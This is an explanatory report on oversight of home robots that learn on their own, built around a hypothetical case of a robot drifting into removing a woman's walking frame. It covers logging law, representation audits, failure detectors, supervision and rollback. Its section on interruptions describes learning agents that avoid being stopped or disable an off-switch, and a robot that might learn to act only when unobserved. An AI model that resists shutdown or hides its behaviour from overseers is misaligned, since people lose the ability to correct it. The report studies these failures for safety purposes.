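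These duties will apply to robots that count as machinery only through the AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the Digital Omnibus, lists Article 19 and the group of requirements that includes Article 12 among those requirements. The list omits Article 26, which requires organisations that use a high-risk system, such as care agencies, to keep the system's logs for at least six months too.

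The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, already has two recording duties of its own. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the control system must allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year after collection. For machinery in general, a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale must be available for five years after each upload. Both records serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation. (Whether an injured person can obtain them in court is a separate matter.)

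Neither duty clearly covers the update that caused the fall. If a fixed monitor performs all the safety functions, the one-year record consists of the monitor's decisions, and nothing that night required it to intervene. The five-year log covers safety software, and the tidying policy arguably isn't safety software. The log requirement also refers to versions that somebody has "uploaded", whereas the robot produced this one itself. A maker could probably comply with both duties and still be unable to explain why its robot took the frame away.

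The minimum periods may also be too short for learned behaviour. A robot can learn a wrong lesson in January that does no harm until the household changes in September. A maker that uses small modules can easily keep the change log for the robot's whole life, but it should delete recordings of the household sooner.

### A camera in the bedroom

The draft standard for the ethical black box allows for camera images and sound clips. Its sample camera image is about 300 kilobytes, so recording one every ten seconds, day and night, would produce 2.65 GB of images a day, far more than a small learning module produces. In a bedroom, the images would also show a woman getting dressed. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open what a black box should record, for how long, and how to protect the privacy of the data. These questions are harder to answer for a robot in a bedroom than for one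 in a warehouse.

*ARC* proposes that robots in care homes rely mainly on thermal and depth sensors, and use colour video only for limited periods of fault diagnosis, with explicit authorisation. It cites research by Baselizadeh and colleagues in which both younger and older people found colour cameras more intrusive than thermal ones. Without colour video, investigators have less detail to work with. A metal walking frame at room temperature barely shows up in a thermal image, for example, though a depth sensor would capture its shape.

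Hashing can reduce the conflict between privacy and proof. If the log entry contains only an image's hash and the robot stores the image separately, the maker can delete the image after a month without breaking the chain. Anyone who has kept a copy can use the hash to check whether it is genuine. But once the images are gone, nobody can repeat the learning to see which evenings caused the drift. A reasonable compromise is to delete most recordings within days and keep encrypted copies of only those that contributed to an update for longer. In this case, that would still mean keeping weeks of pictures of a woman in her armchair.

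### Stated reasons and actual causes

The robot's stated reason can mislead investigators, who will be tempted to start with it because it is the only field in plain English. On the night of the fall it read "clearing bedroom floor", which was true but did not explain why the robot treated the frame as clutter. In other cases the reason may be false, because a language model often writes it while a different network selects the movement, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a robot's critique of its own failure can be convincing but wrong, and that learning from it can make the robot worse or less safe.

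*ARC* would therefore test whether a robot's stated reasoning is consistent with its behaviour. In one of its examples of a good explanation, a robot reports that it chose route B because an obstacle stood on route A. The event log can confirm that the obstacle was there. To find out whether the obstacle caused the choice, an investigator would have to replay the scene without it and see whether the same version of the robot still chose route B.

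Stored versions make such experiments possible, but the investigator has to know what to vary. If she did not already suspect the walking frame, a complete, untampered set of nightly copies would show her only that millions of numbers had changed between versions 39 and 40. To learn that the change concerned walking frames, she would have to examine the representations.

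## Auditing internal representations that have changed

An audit of a robot's internal representations compares two versions of its software to establish what the robot learned between them and whether that explains its behaviour. The investigator of the walking-frame accident needs a plan for choosing which differences to examine, because there are millions of them and nearly all are harmless.

1. *Fix the question.* "Has the robot changed?" is useless, since the answer is always yes. "Does the robot now put away things that somebody needs in order to walk?" could turn out either way.
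2. *Obtain the versions before and after.* She checks their hashes against the log and runs both on the same computer.
3. *Compare behaviour on a fixed test set.* Both versions get the same pictures and simulated rooms, including objects that nobody suspects.
4. *Compare representations.* She looks for objects that have moved in relation to the others.
5. *Test whether a difference causes the behaviour.* She alters that difference alone, runs the robot again and watches what it does.
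6. *Report what remains unknown.* This includes the objects she did not test and the parts of the network she did not examine.

Comparing behaviour requires no access to the network's internals and takes much less effort than the work that follows, so an auditor may be tempted to stop there.

### Four billion possible machines

Riegler argues that it is extremely difficult to infer a machine's mechanism from its inputs and outputs. He imagines a box with four possible inputs, four internal states and four possible outputs. Its output rule assigns one of the four outputs to each of the 16 combinations of input and internal state, so Riegler counts 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion, possible rules. If the rule that moves the box from one internal state to the next can also vary, it has 4¹⁶ possibilities too, and the total rises to 4³², or about 18 billion billion.

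Riegler exaggerates the work in concluding that an observer would have to test 4 billion models to find the right one. An observer who knew the internal state at each moment could work out the whole output rule from 16 observations. The main difficulty is that the state is hidden. Two boxes with different wiring can give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, in which case no behavioural test can distinguish them.

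A test set never covers everything a robot will meet, so robots with different internal representations can behave identically in testing and differently later. For example, one robot might leave a walking frame beside the bed because it represents the frame as something its owner needs, while another might leave it there because the frame in the test was too heavy to move. If somebody buys a lighter frame, the second robot may move it.

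An auditor of software can read every internal state, stop the program halfway through a decision, overwrite a number and let it continue, so Riegler's count does not limit her in the way it limits someone watching an animal. But she still has to find out which of those states affect what the robot does.

### A walking frame in two dimensions

Suppose the home-help robot represents each object by only two numbers. The first is high for things it can move, and the second is high for things that should stay where they are. Between the original version and version 40, only the walking frame's numbers change.

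| Object | Original version | Version 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry basket | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Shoe | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Telephone | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Armchair | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Bookcase | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Walking frame | (1, 1) | (1, 0.2) |

The frame's distance from the laundry basket has fallen from 1 to 0.2. Nobody labels the numbers in a real network, so the auditor needs other ways to find such a change.

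A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's internal numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and compares the total with zero. If the auditor trains a probe on the original version to recognise movable objects that the robot puts away, and considers only movable objects, it might learn

score = 0.5 − z₂

where z₂ is the second number and a positive score means clutter. The frame scores −0.5 in the original version and +0.3 in version 40. Since z₂ falls by 0.02 a night, the score first becomes positive in version 26. The auditor can then check whether the robot's behaviour in simulation changes at the same version.

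If she trained a new probe on version 40 and labelled the frame "leave alone", the probe could put its dividing line at 0.1, classify every object correctly and hide the change.

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures how similarly two versions arrange a whole set of inputs:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two versions' internal numbers, with a row for each picture and a column for each number. The auditor first subtracts each column's average. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means the two arrangements are identical except perhaps for a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale. A value of 0 means no number in one version is linearly correlated with any number in the other.

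For the six objects in the table, CKA is 0.87. If the test set instead has 600 pictures, divided equally among the three original positions, and only one picture shows the walking frame, CKA is 0.998. An auditor who looked only at this figure would conclude that almost nothing had happened. CKA can help her find the layer of a network that has changed most, but she must compare distances object by object to find the walking frame.

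An *intervention* changes internal numbers while the network is running. The auditor shows version 40 the frame beside the bed, overwrites the 0.2 with 1 and lets the robot act. If it leaves the frame alone, the shift was necessary for the behaviour in that scene. If she writes 0.2 into the original version and it takes the frame away, the shift is enough to cause the removal. As a control, she should make equally large changes in random directions, because any large disturbance might stop a robot from tidying.

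### Reading and steering real robot policies

Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers have begun to examine them with methods developed for language models.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) came close to auditing a change in internal representations. They compared the VLA π0-FAST with a copy trained further on DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations. For vectors inside each layer, they listed the words and movement codes that each vector made more likely. Nearly all the largest differences involved movement codes. Common words from the new instructions appeared only 1.2 times as often as before. The extra training had mainly changed which movements the model favoured, with a modest effect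 on the concepts. But such a comparison could easily miss a shift in one concept among thousands.

The same team tested whether these concepts affected movement. They selected vectors associated with words such as "fast" and "slow" and forced them to be active. In ten simulated tasks, the "fast" vectors made an arm controlled by another model, OpenVLA, move about 28 per cent further on average than the "slow" ones. They then used π0-FAST to control a real UR5 arm, which put a toy penguin in a basket and a toy seal on a plate, with ten runs for each setting. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the slowest movements, but "high" and "fast" made little difference. Random vectors also had little effect, which suggests the meaning of the chosen vectors mattered.

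Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made much larger interventions. They recorded a policy's internal activity during one task and injected it while the policy was processing a different scene and instruction. The robot should have adapted the original task to the new scene if the activity represented that task in general terms, or repeated the original path if the activity represented a path. In 1,968 simulated episodes with the model π0.5, the arm followed the old path 99.6 per cent of the time and completed the new task 2.6 per cent of the time. It followed the old path much less often with two other models, SmolVLA (52.1 per cent) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0 per cent).

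The researchers repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm. Injecting activity recorded during block stacking made the arm go for the blocks in all 26 runs, although its instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 runs. Without an injection, the arm never switched tasks in 49 runs, and random injections of the same size made it switch once in 48 runs. When the researchers moved the original object by 10 to 15 cm, the injection still sent the arm to the old position in all 50 runs.

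Grant and colleagues conclude that such policies store movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. This is probably true of the layers they altered, but those layers were at the end of the part of π0.5 that produces movements. An injection there leaves little later processing that could adjust to the new scene, and the arm did go to the displaced object when nothing was injected. The study also found that the vision-language part represents the goal. In four of the five VLAs, an edit there restored the choice of goal when there was no instruction. An auditor who intervened only near the output could easily mistake the robot's final movement plan for everything the network represented about the task.

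The study also shows why a successful probe is not enough to establish how a model will behave. A linear probe could identify which kind of instruction a model had received with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7 per cent of 30 runs, compared with 86.7 per cent under the normal instruction. The network contained information about the kind of instruction but did not use it to refrain. It did use instructions on tasks where the scene left the goal unclear, where its success fell from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent without an instruction. Similarly, a probe might show that version 40 of the home-help robot still represents the frame as a walking aid, even though the tidying policy does not use that information.

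Another tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes work that used these features to distinguish general movements from memorised episodes, a distinction that would help an auditor. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and identified 79 concepts. But switching off a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tried, probably because several features carried the same concept. So if an auditor switches off a "clutter" feature and the robot still takes the frame away, she cannot conclude that clutter did not influence the action.

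### Detecting failure from internal states

Internal activity can also warn an overseer while the robot is working. *SAFE* (2025) trained a small network to read a VLA's final layer and estimate whether the robot was going to fail. The researchers had noticed that failed attempts at different tasks ended up in the same region of the model's internal space. They tested the detector on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, in simulation and on real robots. In one simulated benchmark, they kept three of the ten household tasks out of training. Averaged over the simulated benchmarks, the better version of the detector scored a failed run above a successful one about 78 per cent of the time on unseen tasks, compared with 50 per cent by chance and about 74 per cent for the best alternative.

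An alarm is more useful if it comes before the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLA-TuG, a detector trained to recognise the moments before a failure. The researchers marked when each failure began, and used 228 simulated tasks and 8 real ones. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step and also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp.

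The researchers then chose the alarm threshold so that, with a stated level of confidence, false alarms stayed below one limit and timely detections above another. On familiar kinds of task, both limits held in every run for which the method gave this guarantee. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of such runs. This is a substantial improvement on competing methods, which managed at most 21 per cent, but the limit still failed in up to 60 per cent of runs, so the guarantee is unreliable on unseen tasks. If a robot changes itself, an update can also alter the numbers that the detector reads. Its maker would then have to recalibrate the detector with new successes and failures, perhaps after every update.

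*VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects failures without needing examples of them. One of its two signals is the distance between the policy's current internal activity and its activity on the training data, which can reveal trouble even when the robot's movements look consistent. A maker could measure this distance every night as an easy test for drift, but useful learning would also increase it.

None of these detectors would likely have prevented the fall, because they check for signs that a robot is failing at its task, and the home-help robot was succeeding.

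### How an audit can mislead

Representations can shift while behaviour stays the same. Suppose an update rotates every internal vector and the next layer rotates them back. The robot acts exactly as before and CKA remains 1, but a probe trained on the old version may give meaningless results. Häon and colleagues also warn that a vector that means "up" in one context may have a different effect in another, and that meanings can shift across models, tasks and time. An auditor who found a "clutter" vector in the original version would therefore have to establish its meaning again in a later one.

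A shift in an internal representation can also be an early warning, even when behaviour has not changed. By version 25, the robot's representation of the walking frame had moved halfway towards that of the laundry basket, although the robot still left the frame alone. An audit that compared only behaviour would have found nothing wrong that night, but the next update moved the representation past the point where the robot would leave the frame alone.

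The robot's behaviour can also change while its representations stay fixed. Suppose the tidying policy changes so that the robot puts away any movable object whose second number is below 1.1, instead of below 0.5. The robot will now remove both the walking frame and the telephone, although CKA for the perception module is exactly 1. The auditor would have to examine the policy to find the cause.

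A small loss of internal detail can greatly change a robot's behaviour. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activity with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder that had averaged over 50 positions in the planned movement. The reconstruction preserved more than 95 per cent of the variation in the averaged activity, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent because the averaging had removed the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two versions will act alike.

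An auditor may also find the right difference but misjudge how fundamental it is. Koch points out that changed behaviour does not by itself show whether a system has modified a local rule or its way of learning, and proposes transfer tests to tell which. The auditor could give both versions of the home-help robot several new objects and let each learn where they belong. If both learn in the same way, the robot has probably changed only what it knows about walking frames. If version 40 consistently draws conclusions after one evening where the original needed ten, its learning procedure has probably changed, and correcting its representation of the frame would not be enough.

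Finally, the robot may change again before the audit ends. Suppose an auditor spends two weeks on version 20 and correctly reports that it leaves walking frames alone, but the robot in the house is now running version 34, which does not. Nguyen and colleagues argue that evaluation should follow a robot as it changes instead of examining one fixed version. For example, a program could run the behavioural tests and probes on every new version and call in a person only when a result changes sharply. For anything that might injure someone, it would be safer to suspend learning until the auditor has finished.

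### Who should audit, and with what access

The maker is best placed to run routine audits because it has the software, the computers and the engineers who know how the network works, and no outsider could examine 10,000 robots every night. But the maker also has an interest in finding nothing wrong, especially after an accident. Injuries should therefore be investigated by someone whom the maker did not choose and whose fee does not depend on the result.

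An outside auditor can do only what her access allows:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The robot in the house | Tests of its current behaviour |
| Stored versions that she can run | The same tests before and after an update |
| Permission to read internal activity | Probes and similarity measures |
| Permission to overwrite internal activity | Interventions that test causes |
| The learning procedure, change log and recordings | Repeating the learning to see what caused the change |

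A maker might offer the first two and call this full cooperation. An auditor could then establish that the robot had started to remove walking frames, but not whether a change in its perception or its policy was the cause. If the maker is worried about trade secrets, which is reasonable, it could have her work on its premises, on a computer from which the network's weights can't be copied, as long as she can run her own programs there and use hashes to confirm that she has the right version of the network.

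The auditor should also keep part of her test set secret, because a maker that knows which 200 photographs she will use can train the robot to pass on those. Somebody who knows the household, such as the carer, should help her define the question.

### ARC's scores for robot cognition

*ARC*, the September 2026 preprint from Wybe Labs, also proposes that someone other than the manufacturer assess a robot. It combines three layers. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests the AI model, CRAB (Cognitive Robotics Accreditation Benchmarks) scores the whole robot, and LEA (Levels of Earned Autonomy) authorises one robot to do one kind of task at one site. An independent accredited body would carry out the CRAB assessment. ARC does not settle who would accredit that body or who could issue, suspend and revoke certificates.

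CRAB scores eight aspects of what it calls cognition: situational awareness, planning, human interaction, self-correction, generalisation, energy efficiency, adherence to safety constraints, and transparency of decisions. In healthcare, the last two count double. ARC's example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. Its scores of 920 for safety and 870 for transparency contribute 3,580 after doubling, and its other six scores add up to 4,990. Dividing the total by ten gives an overall score of 857.

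The robot's average score looks good, but it scored only 720 for generalisation, below a minimum of 750, so it would receive only conditional approval. ARC is right to base the decision on the separate scores instead of the average. But the minimum for generalisation is an optional addition that ARC applies in this example, and the scores are illustrative rather than taken from an assessment of a real robot.

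The preprint states that CRAB does not yet fully specify how to construct test scenarios, score them or check that assessors agree. Two assessors could therefore give the same robot 700 and 800 for generalisation, with no way to tell which score was right. ARC also presents its thresholds for greater autonomy as proposals that have not been empirically validated. It proposes calibrating them with data from ROBOWELL, a Nordic research programme on robots in residential care that runs until 2029, but describes talks with the programme as a future step.

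Some of ARC's evidence is also weaker than it appears. In one scenario, a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin, and the robot should refuse and call a nurse. ARC claims that leading models already fail at this kind of judgement, citing violation rates above 30 per cent in tests by Jindal and colleagues. But those tests covered physical limits such as payload, and a model that misjudges a 10 kg limit may still correctly refuse to hand out insulin.

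Wybe Labs wrote both CRAB and LEA, so it has an interest in the conclusion that adequate governance needs all three layers. If regulators adopted the scheme, meeting the company's standards would become part of bringing a robot to market. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the preprint invites criticism and pilot studies. But a score of 857 is very weak evidence of how safe a robot is until someone without that interest has applied CRAB to real robots and checked whether its scores predict accidents.

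CRAB also assesses what a robot does and how it explains itself, and none of its eight aspects requires anyone to examine internal representations. To catch later changes, ARC relies on LEA, which makes a robot's authorisation depend on its continuing record, including how often people have to intervene. The home-help robot's record would have been excellent unless somebody had logged an intervention each time the carer brought the walking frame back.

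## Supervising, stopping and restoring the robot

Each time the carer brought the walking frame back to the armchair, she undid what the robot had done without changing what it would do next. She could have switched the robot off, but she had no way to pause its learning or return it to an earlier version. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, divides control over a thing into several dimensions: whether it follows a person's wishes, and whether that person understands it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change or stop it. Different people may hold different parts of this control. For a home robot, it is useful to separate seven powers:

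| Power | Information needed | Time available | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a task | What the robot will do, and to whose things | Minutes or hours | Resident or carer |
| Watch | A live view and warnings | Continuous | Anyone present, or a remote operator |
| Take over | A live view, the robot's posture and load | Several seconds | A trained operator, with the resident's consent |
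| Stop | Only that something looks wrong | A second or two | Anyone in the room |
| Pause learning | A suspicion that the robot is learning something wrong | Until the next update | Resident, carer or maker |
| Roll back | Which version was sound, and what the robot has learned since | Hours or days | The maker's technician, with the household's agreement |
| Withdraw the robot | Its record, and how the household would manage without it | Days, or none after a serious injury | Resident, care agency, maker or authority |

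Stopping the robot should require less knowledge and authority than supervising or restoring it. An unnecessary stop usually wastes only a few minutes, so even a visiting grandchild should be able to order one without giving a reason. Someone who knows what the robot has learned should handle any rollback, because a careless one can erase something that keeps the resident safe.

Pausing the learning has very little downside, and a maker could easily let everyone in the household do it. The carer did not know why the frame kept moving, but she could still have pressed a "stop learning" button at the end of the third week. The robot would then have stayed at about version 21, five nights before the version that first treated the frame as clutter.

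### Three metres in two seconds

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 3 m in the two seconds its supervisor takes to notice a problem and press the stop button. With the brakes from the earlier examples, it needs another 0.34 m to come to rest. If the stop command goes over the internet, a delay of a quarter of a second adds nearly 0.4 m. Few bedrooms are long enough for the total of about 3.7 m, so the automatic safety monitor has to prevent collisions.

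A supervisor usually needs more time to take over from a robot than to stop it, because the supervisor must first understand what the robot is doing. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers of automated cars took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent.

People are better at stopping slow mistakes. On the night of the fall, the robot rolled the walking frame 6 m to the hall, which takes 12 seconds at 0.5 m/s. Someone who was watching and understood what was happening could have stopped it well before it got there.

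A remote supervisor with ten robots might not have been watching. If she looks at each screen in turn for two seconds, each robot goes unobserved for 18 seconds at a time, long enough to take a frame out of a bedroom. She could wait for alarms instead, but at the error rate that Rachman and colleagues use as an illustration, each robot makes 100 mistakes a day, so ten robots make one every 43 seconds over a twelve-hour day. Most would be harmless, such as a dropped sock, but she has to examine each one to know. If that takes 30 seconds, she is busy 69 per cent of the time, and if the mistakes come at random, about two in three happen while she is dealing with another. With fifteen robots, she would need 12.5 hours to examine a twelve-hour day's mistakes.

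One person can supervise many robots only if most of her decisions can wait. She can approve tasks, pause learning and investigate complaints for a whole street, but she cannot be the last protection against a robot that is about to hurt someone.

### Watching for failures that rarely happen

Better robots would reduce the supervisor's workload, but they would also make her less likely to notice the remaining failures. In 1993, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while also watching for engine faults that an automated system missed. The volunteers caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability was constant, but about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. They did much better when monitoring was their only task. A carer who monitors the robot while she cooks also has to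 divide her attention, which makes failures harder to catch.

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely, even when they are looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A supervisor of a reliable robot would see failures far less often than one time in a hundred.

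The problem also occurs outside laboratories. In 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The driver's job was to intervene when the automation failed, but American investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so airports insert images of fictitious ones into their X-ray pictures. A robot maker could similarly show supervisors an occasional recording of a robot taking away a walking frame or a telephone. This would keep supervisors in practice and let the maker measure how many such mistakes they catch. Shorter shifts would probably help too, but neither measure helps a supervisor who does not know that the object matters.

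### Remote operators in home robots

1X's remote operators mainly do chores that NEO cannot yet do, in sessions that owners book. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it said operators could not take control without the owner's approval. It also said owners could put parts of the home off limits and have software blur people in the operator's view.

A Mondaq article puts NEO's autonomy at roughly 60 to 70 per cent, with an operator in California handling the rest through a virtual-reality headset. The article gives no source for these figures and does not define what they measure. They could refer to working time, chores or individual movements, and each would mean something different for supervision.

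An operator who works by appointment can fill in for the robot but cannot reliably supervise its safety. No operator would have seen the robot take away the woman's walking frame unless she had booked a session for 9:50 p.m. Constant supervision would have required a stranger to watch her bedroom every night. A robot could instead send a picture and ask for help when it is uncertain, but this one was not uncertain about the frame, so it would not have asked.

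### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The traditional emergency stop cuts power to the motors. On a factory arm, brakes then hold the joints, but a two-legged robot falls over. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg), and quotes a safety engineer's warning that one without power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers told Mint that they knew of no one seriously hurt by a humanoid.

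If a robot that weighs 80 kg and stands 1.8 m tall topples like a rigid, uniform rod, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. The fall releases about 700 joules, as much as dropping the robot from 0.9 m. The robot could fall on anyone within 1.8 m.

A better stop brings the robot into a stable squat or sitting position before the power goes off. For two or three seconds, the stop depends on software that can still balance the robot, so an update that damages balance also damages the stop. This is a good reason to put a validated walking controller off limits to updates, using the power that Nguyen and colleagues give to people in their outermost layer of defence. The right final position also depends on the task. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that industrial teams should define approved exit states for when a robot's authorisation is withdrawn. A home robot needs them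 too, because it may be holding a pan of boiling water or helping someone out of a chair.

A robot that can no longer keep its balance may still be able to limit the damage from its fall. Neura Robotics told Mint that its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover after a fault such as an unresponsive knee and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller humanoid, the Unitree G1, to fall with less damage. A small network reads the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements 50 times a second and estimates whether a fall has become unavoidable. When it estimates that one has, a separate falling policy takes control of the joints. The researchers generated 81,920 simulated walks that ended in falls by pushing the robot, tripping it, delaying its commands or disturbing its sensors. In training the falling policy, they weighted a blow to the head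 or hands 1,000 times as heavily as one to the shins.

In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the policy reduced the average peak contact force by 68.3 per cent and the peak joint torque by 78.4 per cent, compared with leaving the walking controller running. This comparison is weak because a walking controller is not designed for falling. Compared with damping mode, in which the joints yield but resist fast movement, the policy reduced contact force by 59 per cent. On the real robot, it reduced the peak impulse by 22.1 per cent relative to damping mode. All these figures measure damage to the robot, and the policy's training included no people. The predictor gave an average of 0.41 seconds' warning. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.66 m in that time, about half the G1's height.

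The predictor misclassified 0.06 per cent of stable states as falls. At 50 checks a second, that would be 108 errors an hour, each of which could make a steady robot drop to the floor. Ordinary walking should cause far fewer, because the test walks were full of disturbances and errors probably come in clusters. The predictor raised no false alarms when the researchers gently pushed the real robot. But when they switched to a controller with a different gait, they had to retrain the predictor, although the falling policy still worked. A robot that changes its own gait might therefore need a new fall predictor each time. SafeFall also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it offers little protection on stairs. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes a single learned policy for preventing falls, softening impacts and getting the robot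 up again.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for around May 2028. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. The draft excludes household robots and refers to other standards for them, such as ISO 13482. ISO listed the revised edition of that standard as a final draft awaiting approval. Balancing robots may therefore be common in homes before a standard specific to balancing applies even in factories.

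### How interruptions distort learning

Stopping a robot that learns may also change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. In a simplified version, sorting earns a reward of 0.6 and fetching earns 1, so the robot should fetch. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. This reduces the average reward for fetching to 0.5, so the robot learns to avoid interruption by staying indoors, even though its task has not changed.

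Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of as part of the task. If π is the robot's own policy and π_INT is the policy for interruptions, such as standing still, the robot chooses its action from the mixture

θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π

In the simplest case, I is 1 when the robot has received the stop signal and 0 otherwise. θ is the probability that it obeys the signal. A learning robot is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid or seek out the stop button.

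Whether a robot has this property depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term value of taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new situation s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken in s′)

where γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a home robot goes into a bedroom, for which it gets no immediate reward. Tidying the bedroom is worth 1, standing still there is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. If the carer stops the robot on half its visits, Q-learning still values entering the room at 0.9, because it uses the best available action. Sarsa includes the forced standing still and values entering at 0.45. If tidying the hall is worth 0.6, the Sarsa robot learns to avoid the bedroom and the Q-learning robot does not.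 Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safe by replacing the forced action in its target with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

The proofs assume a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, with bounded rewards and suitably decreasing learning rates. The robot must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, while increasingly choosing the action it estimates to be best. A home does not satisfy these assumptions, since nothing the robot does later can undo a broken hip.

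The robot must also sometimes ignore the stop signal, though less and less often, so that it still explores enough. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong show to be sufficient, a robot could still ignore 1 per cent of signals in a situation it had visited 10,000 times. A designer can choose a lower starting rate, but not zero. That is unacceptable for an emergency stop, so a separate stop that always works is worth having even if it weakens the guarantee about learning.

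Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, is safely interruptible in a weaker sense in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable learner must resist being switched off. They leave open whether all methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safely interruptible so easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies standard policy-gradient methods, which are common in robot walking, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. In the paper's test, a simulated agent may be switched off in a corridor, but it can disable the switch by taking a longer route to press a button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that interrupting individual robots in a fleet can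 also alter what a central server learns for all of them.

For the walking-frame robot, the more serious problem is that the theory assumes a correct reward. A safely interruptible robot is designed not to learn from being stopped, so even if the carer had stopped it every time it touched the frame, it would still have rated removing the frame as a good action. If it had learned from her objections, it might have learned only to move the frame when she was out, since an evening counts as a success when nobody objects. She needs one button to stop the robot and another to mark what it did as wrong. The second has to lower the value of that action whether or not anyone is watching next time.

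### Restoring an earlier version

After the fall, the maker should suspend learning and copy version 40, with its memory and logs, before changing anything. Otherwise the rollback would destroy the evidence that investigators need.

The technician then has to choose which version to restore. Version 25 is the latest one that leaves the frame alone, but it is only one night's drift away from the mistake. The drift began with the first update, so only the original version is free of it. Version 10 would be a compromise, though it has already lost a fifth of the original distance between the frame and the laundry baskets.

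When the technician restores the robot's weights, she must also remove or quarantine its memories of the dozens of evenings on which nobody objected, because the robot can learn the same lesson from them again. She must also restore any changed settings of the learning procedure. But she should keep the recent body model, because the brakes and the wrist are still worn. The restored robot may then combine parts that have never worked together, such as an old policy and a recent body model.

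Fleet synchronisation can also bring the mistake back. If the robot has uploaded data from its evenings, the maker may already have trained a new release on it, and the restored robot could download the same mistake within a week. The maker must block automatic updates to this robot, remove the harmful episodes from the shared data and check any release that used them. Robots in other houses may have learned the same thing.

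Finally, somebody must test the restored robot's protected skills, in simulation and in the house, with a walking frame beside the bed. The maker must also correct the measure of success before the robot resumes learning, or the drift will start again.

A rollback can make the house more dangerous. Suppose that on the twelfth night the robot learned to keep its charging cable off the route from the bed to the bathroom, and on the thirtieth it learned to let the woman pass before entering the corridor. Version 10 does neither, so restoring it would give her back her walking frame but she might trip over the cable. She may also have come to rely on the robot waiting for her, without knowing that it had to learn to do so.

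The maker could avoid some of this loss by starting from the original version and retraining it without the harmful episodes. Forty 15-minute updates would take ten hours. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes from a robot's experience is likely to bias its learning. Removing harmful episodes could do the same, so the new version would need full testing. If the lesson about the cable were stored in its own add-on module, the technician could keep that module. She could also write the lesson as a fixed rule outside the learned software, where a rollback would not erase it.

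### Oversight and correction in European law

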